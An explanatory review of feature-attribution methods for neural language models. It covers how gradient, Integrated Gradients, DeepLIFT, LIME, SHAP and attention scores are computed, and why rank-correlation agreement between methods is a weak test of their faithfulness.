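# Diagnostic tests for feature-attribution explanations in neural language models

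## What a feature attribution claims, and what there is to check

A feature attribution gives each token in a text a score for how much it contributed to a particular output of a language model. Tokens are the words, or pieces of longer words, that the model takes as input. Researchers also call the scores saliency or salience, and software usually shows them as a heat map over the text. A developer might use an attribution to check whether a classifier has learned an accidental pattern in its training data. A doctor might want one before acting on a model's advice, which is a more demanding use.

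Take a line from a film review, "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", and a classifier that gives it a 0.98 probability of being positive. Suppose the same classifier gives 0.50 to a blank input. Leaving out the commas, an attribution method might return these scores (the numbers are invented):

| a | gorgeous | witty | seductive | movie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

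They add up to 0.48, the distance from 0.50 to 0.98. Many methods aim for this property, which goes by the name of completeness. If $f$ is the model's output, $x$ the input, $x'$ a reference input (here the blank one) and $\phi_i$ the score of token $i$, then

$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(x').$$

Most tests use only part of the information in the full list of scores. Sorting the tokens by score gives an ordering (gorgeous, witty, seductive, movie, a) but discards the distances between scores. Keeping only the top of the ordering, say "gorgeous" and "witty", gives a rationale, which is a subset of tokens marked as the reason for the output. People produce rationales too, by marking the words they think justify a label.

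Three kinds of model recur in this research. A BiLSTM reads a text one token at a time, once in each direction, and keeps a running summary. A BERT-type encoder is a Transformer, a network whose stacked attention layers let each token's representation draw on all the others at once; DistilBERT is a smaller version. A decoder-only generator such as Llama predicts each token from the earlier ones, so the output to explain is often the probability of the next token. All three first turn each token into an embedding, a vector of typically several hundred numbers.

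### How the methods compute their scores

The methods that need the least computation use the gradient. A backward pass through the network computes a rate for each number in a token's embedding. The rate is how fast the output would change if that number changed slightly. Each token has several hundred of these rates, which the method combines into one score, for instance by taking their L2 norm (their length as a vector), their L1 norm (the sum of their absolute values) or their mean. Gradient times input instead takes the dot product of the rates and the embedding, which can be negative for a token that counts against the label.

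Gradients have a known weakness called saturation. When a model is already nearly certain, small changes to the input barely affect its output, even if a token contributed a lot to that certainty. Sarpong and Commey (2026) illustrate this with $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$ in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics behind these methods. The output rises from 0 to about 0.993 between $x=0$ and $x=1$, but the slope at $x=1$ is only 0.034, so a gradient taken there makes the input look almost irrelevant.

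Integrated Gradients repairs this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a reference input to the actual one. For each number $x_j$ in the embeddings,

$$IG_j = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_j}\,d\alpha,$$

and a token's score is the sum over its own numbers. Adding up the slopes along the whole route recovers the whole climb, 0.993 in the example, which is why the method satisfies completeness. Software approximates the integral with a finite number of steps, commonly between 50 and 1,000.

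DeepLIFT also needs a reference input, but it doesn't average over many steps. It runs the network on both inputs, records how much each internal unit differs between the two runs, and distributes the difference in output backward through the layers so that the contributions sum to that difference. In simple networks the result comes close to Integrated Gradients. Sarpong and Commey note that this doesn't hold with attention layers, so the two methods are distinct on a Transformer.

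Leave-one-out, or occlusion, scores a token without computing gradients. It removes or replaces the token, runs the model again, and uses the drop in the output as the score. These scores can be misleading when tokens are redundant. If a sentence has three glowing adjectives, removing any one may barely lower the output, so all three score near zero.

LIME masks random subsets of a sentence's tokens and runs the model on each masked variant. It then fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to variants close to the original sentence, and uses each token's coefficient as its score.

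Shapley-value methods come from game theory. The documentation of shapiq, a library for computing Shapley values, gives a sentiment-analysis example in which each word is a player and the value of a coalition is the model's sentiment score with only those words present. A word's Shapley value is the average change in that score when the word joins the coalition, taken over every order in which the words can be added. Five words have 32 possible coalitions and twenty have over a million, so in practice people use approximations from the SHAP family. KernelSHAP fits a regression much like LIME's, but with special weights, Grad-SHAP builds on Integrated Gradients, and Deep-SHAP builds on DeepLIFT.

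Attention weights are a different sort of object, because the model computes them anyway. An attention layer forms a weighted combination of token representations, and an attention-based explanation takes the weights as importance scores. In a BiLSTM those weights apply to running summaries, which already contain information from neighbouring tokens. A Transformer has many layers of attention, and information mixes further at each one. Attention rollout tries to follow the mixing: it averages each layer's attention matrix $A^{(\ell)}$ with the identity matrix $I$, so that every token keeps part of itself, and multiplies the results,

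$$\tilde{A} = \prod_{\ell} \tfrac{1}{2}\left(A^{(\ell)} + I\right).$$

Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, used attention rollout for DistilBERT and raw attention weights for a BiLSTM. They state that rollout assumes tokens combine linearly from layer to layer, in proportions that depend only on the attention weights. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, doubt that attention is worth using for explanation. They argue that the usual goal is to tell a developer which input tokens mattered most, and that methods built for this purpose serve it better than attention weights do.

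### The choices inside a method

None of these procedures runs without decisions that the name of the method does not settle. Sarpong and Commey sort them into five.

| Choice | What it settles | Methods that depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What the absence of a token means | SHAP methods |
| Reference (baseline) | The point of comparison | Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, Grad-SHAP |
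| Path | The route from the reference to the input | Integrated Gradients |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered inputs count as nearby | LIME, leave-one-out |
| Conservation rule | The quantity that passes backward through the network | DeepLIFT |

A simple example is a model that multiplies its two inputs, $f = x_1 x_2$, with both inputs set to 1. From the reference (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each input a score of 1/2. From the reference (1, 0), it gives the first input 0 and the second 1, because only the second differs from the reference. Both answers are correct for their reference. Leave-one-out, with zero as the replacement, gives each input a score of 1, because replacing either one makes the product zero. These scores sum to 2, although the output is 1.

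Such products are common in language. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) shows a negative review whose sentiment depends on the phrase "very little positive". The paper's method, Grad-ELLM, placed the phrase among its top 10% of tokens, while other methods tended to pick "positive" alone or tokens near it. This is a single example, chosen to illustrate the paper's own method, but it shows how hard it is to represent a phrase with one score per word.

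For text the reference is especially hard to choose, because no word plainly means "nothing". A common choice is the padding token, which fills out short texts to a fixed length. *IMDB TorchText Interpret*, a tutorial for the attribution library Captum, uses it. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, argues that training never adjusts the padding token's embedding, so it could lie close to some words and far from others. The mask symbol should be more neutral, because it stands in for many different words during the training of BERT-type models. Enguehard compared the two references on a DistilBERT classifier for SST-2, a standard collection of sentences from film reviews. The comparison measured comprehensiveness, the fall in the model's confidence after the top-scored fifth of the tokens is masked. Integrated Gradients scored 0.251 with padding and 0.445 with the mask symbol.

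Changing the reference also changed which path scored better. A straight line between two embeddings passes through points that correspond to no word, so Discretized Integrated Gradients, an earlier variant, steps through real words instead. In Enguehard's comparison, this variant scored higher than the ordinary method with padding as the reference (0.310 to 0.251) but lower with the mask symbol (0.384 to 0.445). *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (Sinha Roy and Kundu, 2024) has since proposed another path that stays near real words, and reports that it performs best on almost all of the paper's measures. Given the reversal in Enguehard's comparison, this result would be more convincing if it held under more than one reference.

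Enguehard objects that the straight line moves every word at once, so the half-blended sentences along it may mean something else entirely. Sequential Integrated Gradients moves one word at a time and holds the rest fixed. It scored 0.466 with padding as the reference and 0.473 with the mask symbol, so the choice of reference hardly mattered here. The method requires one full computation per word.

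Even the choice of how to combine several hundred numbers into one score can decide how well an attribution method does in tests. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, rated attribution methods on several tests and averaged the results on a scale from 0 to 1. On a BERT model that judged whether one sentence follows from another, gradient times input scored 0.796 when they combined the numbers by L2 norm and 0.364 when they took the mean. Random scores got 0.201. They suspect that averaging so many values smooths out the differences. For the plain gradient, the same switch made almost no difference (0.781 against 0.772), so these results don't give users a general rule for choosing between the two.

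*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from SST-2, a sentence that mentions Eastwood. For one BERT classifier, the name gets the highest score in the sentence from the L2 norm of the gradient, the lowest from gradient times input and from LIME, and a middling one from Integrated Gradients. A developer who suspected that the classifier associates names with labels could not tell from these scores whether the sentence supported the suspicion.

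### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on separating two ways an attribution can be good. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output.

Suppose a quirk in the training data has led the film-review classifier to label a text positive whenever it contains "movie" rather than "film", regardless of the other words. An attribution that puts all the weight on "movie" is then faithful, but most readers would think it was wrong. An attribution that highlights "gorgeous", "witty" and "seductive" looks right but is false. That attribution does more damage because it gives readers no reason to look further. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend,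 along with an explanation, and assumes that the explanation gives the actual basis for the prediction.

Usefulness doesn't prove faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the better-looking explanations, catch more of the model's mistakes and perform better at their task, even though the highlights are unrelated to how the model works.

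They also warn against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. Any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so a determined critic will always find inputs where the two differ. A user needs to know whether a method is faithful enough for this model and this kind of input. They treat a heat map as a testable claim that some parts of the input mattered more than others.

### Why there is no answer key

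For an ordinary trained model, such a claim cannot be checked by comparing the scores with the true ones, because there are no true scores to compare with. Every step of the model's calculation can be inspected, but the steps are operations on millions or billions of numbers, and none of them is marked as a reason for the output. People cannot supply the true scores either. As Jacovi and Goldberg observe, anyone who understood the model well enough to write them down would not need an attribution.

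There may not be a single correct attribution. An ordering of tokens captures only a small part of what a model does, and Neely and colleagues point out that many different orderings may be equally faithful. In the sample sentence, perhaps there is no correct answer to whether "a" should rank above or below "movie". The same problem appears in the product example, where (1/2, 1/2) and (0, 1) are both exact but differ because they use different references.

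Researchers have therefore used four substitutes for the missing ground truth. One is human annotation, in which people mark the words that justify a label and the attribution should pick out the same words. This is comparatively cheap for text, but it measures plausibility, and a plausible attribution can be far from the truth, as with the classifier that relies on "movie".

Planted evidence comes closer to a real answer key, because the right answer is known at least for the planted part. The experimenter inserts an artificial token that determines the label, trains a model on the altered data, confirms that the model relies on the token, and then checks whether the attribution ranks it at the top. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, cautions that a method that recovers planted evidence will not necessarily do as well on real data.

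In an intervention, researchers take a trained model and, without retraining it, delete the high-scoring tokens from its input, alter its attention weights or scramble its parameters. They then measure how the output or the explanation changes. This tests the model itself, but deleting words also produces sentences unlike any in its training data.

The remaining substitute is another attribution method. If attention weights rank the tokens in much the same order as a gradient method does, the agreement is treated as evidence for the attention weights. This comparison requires a second set of scores but no annotators or retraining, and it assumes that the second set is close to correct.

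## Checking attention by rank correlation with other methods

Judging one attribution method against another became common in language research after Jain and Wallace (2019) applied the idea to attention weights in *Attention is not Explanation*. Papers of the time often presented attention weights as showing which words a model had relied on, and Jain and Wallace knew of no formal evaluation of that interpretation. They reasoned that if attention weights are a faithful explanation, they should correlate with other measures of a word's importance, and they measured this correlation with Kendall's tau.

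### How Kendall's tau works

Tau compares two orderings of the same tokens, one pair of tokens at a time. If both orderings place the same member of the pair higher, the pair is concordant. Otherwise it is discordant. A text of $n$ tokens has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. With $C$ concordant pairs, $D$ discordant pairs and no ties,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

In the film-review sentence, the invented scores gave the ordering "gorgeous", "witty", "seductive", "movie", "a". Suppose a second method gives "witty", "gorgeous", "seductive", "a", "movie". The five tokens form ten pairs. The two orderings differ on two pairs, "gorgeous" and "witty" and "movie" and "a", and agree on the other eight, so tau is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6.

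Identical orderings give a tau of 1, reversed orderings give −1, and unrelated orderings give 0 on average. The share of pairs that the two methods order the same way is $(1+\tau)/2$. A tau of 0.4 therefore means they agree on 70% of pairs, and a tau of 0.1 means 55%, while unrelated orderings would average 50%.

Kendall's tau counts every pair of tokens equally, so the disagreement about "movie" and "a", which hardly matters, lowers tau as much as the one about "gorgeous" and "witty". Chance also affects tau more in short texts. For two random orderings, the standard deviation of tau is $\sqrt{2(2n+5)/(9n(n-1))}$, which is about 0.25 for ten tokens and 0.05 for 180.

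### The experiment of Jain and Wallace

The main model was a BiLSTM with one attention layer. For each test example the procedure was as follows.

1. The model reads the text. The BiLSTM produces a running summary $h_t$ at each token, the attention layer gives that summary a weight $\alpha_t$, and the model predicts the label from the weighted sum $\sum_t \alpha_t h_t$. The weights add up to 1 and serve as the attention-based explanation.
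2. A backward pass gives each token a gradient score, which is the absolute value of gradient times input. The attention weights stay fixed during this pass.
3. The experimenter computes leave-one-out scores by deletion. A token's score is half the sum of the absolute changes in the class probabilities. If the positive class falls from 0.98 to 0.80 in a two-class model, the score is 0.18.
4. The experimenter computes tau between the attention weights and the gradient scores, and again between the attention weights and the leave-one-out scores.
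5. The mean of each tau over the test examples is the result for the dataset, with a separate mean for each class.

In step 2, Jain and Wallace chose to hold the attention weights fixed when computing the gradient. A heat map shows one particular set of attention weights, so they wanted to know how the output would respond to a small change in a word under those same weights. The gradient therefore misses any effect a word has by changing where the attention goes. Leave-one-out scores include this effect, and they gave comparable results.

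They ran the same gradient comparison on a much simpler model, an averaging encoder. It processes each word's embedding separately before the attention layer combines the results, so the representation at each position depends only on the word there. The table gives mean tau for six of their datasets, with one figure per class where a dataset has classes.

| Dataset | Mean length in tokens | Attention and gradient, BiLSTM | Attention and gradient, averaging encoder | Attention and leave-one-out, BiLSTM |
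|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film-review sentences) | 19 | 0.40, 0.38 | 0.69, 0.69 | 0.34, 0.33 |
| IMDb (whole film reviews) | 179 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.65, 0.66 | 0.30, 0.31 |
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 115 | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.65, 0.66 | 0.05, 0.14 |
| AG News (world or business) | 36 | 0.42, 0.35 | 0.77, 0.75 | 0.35, 0.32 |
| Anemia (hospital discharge summaries) | 2,188 | 0.42, 0.43 | 0.81, 0.81 | 0.42, 0.44 |
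| CNN (questions about news articles) | 761 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |

On the BiLSTM, attention and the gradient put roughly 70% of token pairs in the same order on SST and about 55% on 20 Newsgroups. Statistical significance is a poor measure of agreement here because it depends on text length. The correlation was significant for 59% of the sentences in one SST class and for every review in one IMDb class, although tau was slightly lower on IMDb, whose texts are longer.

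Jain and Wallace suspect that the cause of the low values is the mixing of words in the BiLSTM's running summaries, since a heat map displays each summary's weight on a single word. The algebra supports them. Write $u$ for the gradient of the output with respect to the weighted sum. With the attention fixed, the gradient for word $t$ is

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_t} = \sum_s \alpha_s \, u \cdot \frac{\partial h_s}{\partial x_t}.$$

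In the averaging encoder, $h_s$ depends on word $t$ only when $s = t$, so the sum reduces to $\alpha_t \, u \cdot \partial h_t / \partial x_t$. The gradient score is then the product of the attention weight and a factor measuring how strongly the word itself affects the prediction. Because the weight scales a word's influence in this encoder, the high correlations are a useful positive control. They show that the procedure can return 0.7 or 0.8 when it should. In the BiLSTM, every term of the sum may contribute, and the link between a word's influence and its own weight can disappear.

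In the published paper, Jain and Wallace are more careful than their title suggests. They say that their two reference measures are insufficient in themselves for interpreting a neural model and are not intended as ground truth. They also concede that how strong a correlation "should" be is subjective. But they argue that poor correlation with more than one reasonable measure should worry anyone who reads attention as explanation. They add that the reference measures correlate better with each other than with attention, by more than 0.2 on average, except on SNLI (a dataset of sentence pairs) when leave-one-out is the reference. They didn't rely on correlation alone, and also tested permuted attention weights and searched for adversarial ones.

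### The same check with more methods and a Transformer

Later papers treated higher correlation with other methods as a goal. Mohankumar and colleagues modified a BiLSTM and presented a higher correlation between its attention weights and Integrated Gradients as a sign of improvement. Neely and colleagues cited this work as an example of what they called "agreement as evaluation" and asked whether the reference methods agree with one another.

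They compared LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP with one another and with attention. They tested a BiLSTM with the same encoder and attention as in the 2019 experiment, and DistilBERT, for which they used attention rollout. Two datasets involved classifying single texts (SST-2 and IMDb), and three involved classifying pairs of texts (SNLI, MNLI and Quora Question Pairs). They trained three copies of each model from different random seeds and explained 500 test examples per dataset for each copy.

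| Comparison | BiLSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution methods with one another, mean over datasets | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Attention with attribution methods, mean over datasets | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Integrated Gradients with DeepLIFT, SST-2 | 0.87 | 0.05 |
| Grad-SHAP with Deep-SHAP, SST-2 | 0.81 | 0.04 |
| LIME with Integrated Gradients, SST-2 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Attention with Integrated Gradients, SST-2 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

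The mean rank correlation between attribution methods leaves out pairs that share most of their computation, such as Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP. Including these pairs would raise the mean.

On the BiLSTM, attention agrees less with the other methods than they do with one another, as it did in 2019. On DistilBERT, attention's score is almost the same, but the other methods agree with one another much less. Attention rollout agrees with the attribution methods slightly better than they agree with one another. A researcher who rejected attention for its score of 0.17 would therefore have to reject the reference methods too.

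The fall from 0.87 to 0.05 for Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT fits the theory, since the two methods are close only in simple networks. The result for Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP is more awkward, because both approximate Shapley values and both are often called simply "SHAP". Agreement also varies a good deal between sentences. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022), the extended version of the study, gives a standard deviation of 0.19 around the mean of 0.05 for Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, so on many sentences these two methods ordered more pairs in opposite ways than in the same way.

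The correlations also vary with the task. On the BiLSTM, the mean correlation over all methods, including attention, was 0.42 for single texts and 0.23 for pairs. The extended paper also reports that replacing the BiLSTM's learned attention with equal weights for every token changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point on each dataset. A low correlation between attention and the other methods is less surprising if the model's accuracy hardly depends on its learned attention weights.

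### Which method should be the standard?

Both papers object that no attribution method has been shown to be reliable enough to serve as a standard for the others. This objection is hard to dispute for DistilBERT but weaker than it looks for the BiLSTM, at least on single texts. On IMDb, LIME, which masks words without computing gradients, had a rank correlation of 0.65 with Integrated Gradients. When two methods that work so differently produce similar rankings, those rankings may well reflect something about the model.

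How much does disagreement prove? Suppose that a text has one true ordering, and let $\tau_A$ and $\tau_B$ be the correlations of methods A and B with it. Whenever A and B order a pair differently, one of them must have that pair wrong. The share of pairs on which they differ therefore can't exceed the sum of their two error rates, which gives

$$\tau_{AB} \geq \tau_A + \tau_B - 1.$$

The DistilBERT average is $\tau_{AB} = 0.11$. If there is a single true ordering, the two methods' correlations with it sum to at most 1.11, so at least one is no higher than about 0.56. Disagreement therefore shows that there is error, but it doesn't identify which method is wrong. Both methods could still be fairly good, since a correlation of 0.55 with the true ordering means ordering about 78% of pairs correctly.

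Agreement between methods offers no comparable guarantee. If one method gives the token at position $t$ a score of $1/t$ and another gives it $1000 - t$, both rank the tokens from first to last, so their tau is exactly 1 for every text and every model, even though neither score depends on the model. Real methods are less crude, but they do share components. Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP, which correlate at 0.97 on SST-2 with the BiLSTM, use the same gradients and used the same padding token as their reference. If padding is a poor reference, the problem affects both methods, and their agreement hides it.

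Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement between two methods is informative only when they share a value function, reference, path and perturbation distribution. A plain gradient and KernelSHAP compute different quantities, so they should not be expected to agree. Before reporting a disagreement, a researcher should check that both methods explain the same output at the same level of detail, then compare their value functions and references, and then measure each method's approximation error by running it with a larger budget. A difference is a substantive disagreement only if it remains after these checks.

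This advice makes disagreement easier to interpret, but it doesn't make agreement a valid test of quality. The more choices two methods share, the more their agreement may be due to those choices.

### Similar heat maps, unrelated rankings

Tau can also be low when two explanations look much the same to a reader. Neely and colleagues show an SST-2 sentence in which nearly every method highlights the word "technically", yet the average tau across the methods is 0.01.

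A small calculation shows how this happens. Let two methods rank ten tokens. They agree on the top two, in the same order, and rank the other eight in exactly opposite orders. Of the 45 pairs, 17 involve at least one of the top two tokens and are concordant. The remaining 28 are discordant, so

$$\tau = \frac{17 - 28}{45} \approx -0.24.$$

A developer who reads only the top of the list would see two identical explanations, and the correlation check would report that they conflict.

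Tau can also be relatively high when two methods disagree about which tokens matter most. If a second method ranks the first method's top two of ten tokens last but otherwise keeps the same order, 29 pairs are concordant and 16 discordant, so tau is 0.29. Although the methods share neither of their top two tokens, this correlation is higher than any dataset average that Neely and colleagues found between attention rollout and an attribution method on DistilBERT.

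Jain and Wallace anticipated part of this objection. They acknowledged that irrelevant words could add noise to tau, but argued that such noise should lower the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out scores just as much, which it did not. They also pointed to the high tau values for the averaging encoder. These are good arguments for the BiLSTM, although they assume that gradients and leave-one-out order the unimportant words no more consistently than attention does. The same arguments can't be made for DistilBERT, because nearly all of its correlations are low.

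### More than one faithful ordering

Disagreement between two methods shows that at least one is wrong only if there is a single correct ranking, and there may not be one. Neely and colleagues give the example of a sentence-pair task, where a word in one sentence may contradict a word in the other. It is unclear which word should rank higher, so a method that favors either one has not made a mistake.

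Their extended paper gives an MNLI example of the problem. One sentence says that many more people "still need our help", and the other says that 10,000 people still do. The methods highlight different tokens, with an average tau of 0.05, and the heat maps don't show which method is right.

This is a sound objection to treating low correlation as proof of failure. However, it shows only that several faithful orderings are possible, not that they include the orderings LIME and DeepLIFT produce for DistilBERT, some of which may be wrong. Taken too far, the objection would excuse any attribution. Jain and Wallace allow that a prediction may have several plausible explanations, but argue that a model should then highlight all of them. When three adjectives each suffice on their own, a method that gives one score per token can highlight all three by scoring them highly, but the scores can't show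 that any one of them would have been enough.

### Comparing only the top tokens

One response to these difficulties is to compare methods only on the tokens that people look at. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) first interviewed 25 data scientists about what they mean by disagreement. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Most relied on the top five to ten features. All but one said that the raw scores of different methods are not comparable, so they did not count a difference in scores alone as disagreement.

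They derived six metrics from these interviews. Four concern the top $k$ features (words, for text), and two concern any set of features a user selects.

| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top $k$ that both methods include |
| Rank agreement | Share of the top $k$ that both include at the same rank |
| Sign agreement | Share of the top $k$ that both include with the same sign |
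| Signed rank agreement | Share of the top $k$ that both include with the same rank and sign |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's coefficient, another correlation between ranks |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs that both methods order alike |

In the ten-token example with the reversed tail, feature agreement at $k=2$ is 1 and tau is −0.24. In the example with the top two moved to the bottom, feature agreement is 0 and tau is 0.29. For a developer interested in the most important words, feature agreement is the better measure in both examples.

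It did not remove the disagreement, however. Krishna and colleagues applied six methods to an LSTM (a recurrent network, like the BiLSTM) that sorted news texts by topic. With $k = 11$, a quarter of the average text length, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Feature agreement was higher among gradient-based methods and reached 0.61 for the plain gradient and gradient times input. Two random selections of 11 words from 44 would have a feature agreement of 0.25 on average.

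The floor can be much higher when there are few features. Some of their experiments used the top five features from COMPAS, a seven-feature dataset about criminal defendants. Any two selections of five from seven share at least three, so feature agreement cannot fall below 0.6, and random selections average 0.71. A top-$k$ score therefore means little without the random baseline for the same $k$ and input length.

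*Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2023) examines how the choice of $k$ affects measured agreement between methods. The experiments used DistilBERT on e-SNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which annotators have marked the important words. The metric, agreement@k, gives each token a relevance equal to the share of methods that place it in their top $k$, then averages the relevance over all tokens that at least one method selected. If two methods select four tokens each and share two, the two shared tokens have a relevance of 1 and the other four have 0.5, so the agreement is 0.67. Two methods with no selected tokens in common would still score 0.5, because one of the two methods selected each token.

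For most pairs of methods, agreement rose with $k$. Kamp and colleagues therefore proposed setting $k$ from the scores, separately for each method and sentence. Their rule selects a token if its score exceeds both neighbours' scores and the sentence's mean score. It selected about 4.5 tokens per sentence for a SHAP method and 7.3 for Integrated Gradients, while annotators had marked about four.

The gains were modest. For gradient times input, dynamic selection improved agreement by 0.10 over a fixed $k$ of 1 and by 0.02 over a fixed $k$ of 4, but it gave no improvement over fixed values above 5. Part of the gain for Integrated Gradients may come from selecting more tokens. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024), which revises the procedure, notes that setting $k$ too high raises agreement artificially, while setting it too low leaves out important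 tokens.

The peak rule also assumes that an explanation should treat neighbouring tokens as one signal. It selects only "gorgeous" from "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" (again without the commas). It skips "witty", which has the second-highest score, because the token next to it scores higher. The assumption makes more sense for a phrase such as "a man in a suit" than for a list of adjectives that each support the label.

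Rank-biased overlap avoids a sharp cut-off by giving more weight to agreement near the top of the lists. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) uses it alongside Kendall's tau and Spearman's coefficient to compare methods that score training examples instead of tokens. The paper presents the result as a measure of the methods' similarity, which is a safer claim than one about their quality. The position-based methods described above agree perfectly at every $k$, so changing $k$ or the weighting does not help with them.

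### When a correlation does measure quality

Neely and colleagues reject rank correlation except when the true ranking is known, in which case they consider correlation with it a legitimate score. Knowing the true ranking requires data or a model built for the purpose, as in the tests with planted evidence. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) moves in this direction. It first compares methods pairwise, using measures that include Kendall's tau, and then uses simulations to examine whether the attributions are correct.

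*Contrast-CAT* (2025) also uses tau to compare a method with itself, by correlating the orderings it gives for different predicted classes. A low value is good, because a method that returns the same ordering for every class explains little about why the model chose one of them. Several gradient-based methods scored below 0.05, while raw attention and attention rollout stayed near 1.0 because their weights do not depend on the class.

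This is a real limitation of attention, and the test finds it without using a second method as a standard. But the test can be unfair in a two-class model, where the probability of "negative" is one minus the probability of "positive", so the two gradients differ only in sign. A method that uses only the length of the gradients will rank the words identically for both classes and score 1, even if it has correctly identified the words the model is sensitive to.

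### Agreement as evidence in recent studies

Researchers still use agreement between methods to support claims about explanations. *CALM* (2026), which presents a culture-aware language model, plots the average SHAP and LIME scores of 50 tokens from a dataset of stereotypes. Both methods give high scores to words such as "terrorist" and "sexist", and the paper describes this as attribution consistency. The 50 tokens are those with the highest average score across the two methods, so a word with a high score from one method and a low score from the other is less likely to appear in the plot. SHAP and LIME are also similar in their common forms, since both fit or average the model's responses to masked inputs.

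In *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification*, Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues (2026) go further, proposing agreement between methods as a signal of how reliable a prediction is. They applied five methods to DeBERTa-v3, a BERT-type encoder that sorted medical abstracts into five categories. They compared the methods' top 20 tokens using the Jaccard index, the number of tokens two methods share divided by the number that at least one of them selected. The mean was 0.27, or roughly eight or nine shared tokens out of 20. Agreement was highest for an abstract about tumours (0.33) and lowest for one in the vague category of general pathological conditions (0.17), where the model was right only 6% of the time.

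That proposal may be right, but there is little evidence for it. The comparison used five abstracts, one per category, and the model had classified all of them correctly, including the one from the category it usually gets wrong. Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues acknowledge that more texts are needed and leave measures of faithfulness to future work. Even if thousands of texts showed a link between agreement and accuracy, it would help a user judge whether a prediction is reliable, but not whether the model used the tokens the methods agreed on. In the nervous-system abstract, all five methods selected "flap", a surgical term. The model may have relied on that word, and removing it and rerunning the model would test this more directly than applying a sixth method.

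*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds agreement between explanations to a model's training objective. The resulting model may be easier to explain, but high agreement is then weaker evidence that the explanations are faithful, because the model was trained to produce it.

### Diagnostic tests or human judgement

The two papers by Neely and colleagues differ on what should replace agreement as a way to evaluate attribution methods. The 2021 paper recommends that practitioners stop using agreement and use diagnostic tests instead, such as the set that Atanasova and colleagues proposed. The 2022 paper recommends trying various methods and having a human judge whether the explanations match intuition for the use case at hand, and it presents diagnostic tests as something to combine with this process.

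The later advice addresses a practical need, since people have to be able to use the explanations. In the paper's example, a content moderator must decide whether a model was right to remove a post as misinformation, and an explanation that pointed to the problematic passage would save time. But people who judge explanations by intuition are judging plausibility. If the model had actually reacted to the post's unusual punctuation, a moderator choosing between attribution methods would probably still prefer one that highlighted a dubious medical claim.

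## Testing attention by changing the weights

A researcher can also test attention weights without a second attribution method, by changing the weights and checking whether the prediction changes. In a BiLSTM with one attention layer, this takes little computation. The text and the running summaries stay the same, so the model repeats only its last step, predicting the label from the weighted sum. Suppose the attention layer puts most of the weight in the film-review sentence on "gorgeous". If the researcher moves that weight to "movie" and the probability of a positive label stays at 0.98, the prediction did not depend on the weight being on "gorgeous".

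### Shuffled weights and adversarial weights

Jain and Wallace ran two tests of this kind. They measured changes in the output by total variation distance (TVD), the same half-sum of absolute changes in the class probabilities that they used for leave-one-out scores. For the difference between two sets of attention weights they used Jensen-Shannon divergence,

$$\mathrm{JSD}(\alpha, \alpha') = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(\alpha \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(\alpha' \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(\alpha + \alpha'),$$

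with $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_t p_t \ln (p_t/q_t)$. It is 0 for identical weights and reaches its maximum, $\ln 2$ or about 0.69, when no token has weight in both sets. In a two-token text, swapping weights of 0.8 and 0.2 gives 0.19.

The shuffling test reassigns the weights to the tokens at random 100 times and takes the median TVD. In many texts one token had a large share of the attention, yet shuffling barely changed the output. One negative IMDb review, which the model gave a 0.01 probability of being positive, had a median TVD of 0.006. The main exception was Diabetes, a set of hospital discharge summaries in which the model has to recognise diabetic patients. For the positive cases, shuffling changed the prediction a lot. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few tokens strongly indicate the diagnosis, and that the prediction drops when those tokens get little attention.

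In the adversarial test, an optimiser searches for weights whose JSD from the original weights is as large as possible, while keeping the TVD within 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). It often found weights close to the maximum JSD. In the negative review, the original weights had highlighted "waste", from "what a waste of time", while the adversarial weights highlighted "was" and the output was still 0.01. Such weights were again harder to find for the positive Diabetes cases.

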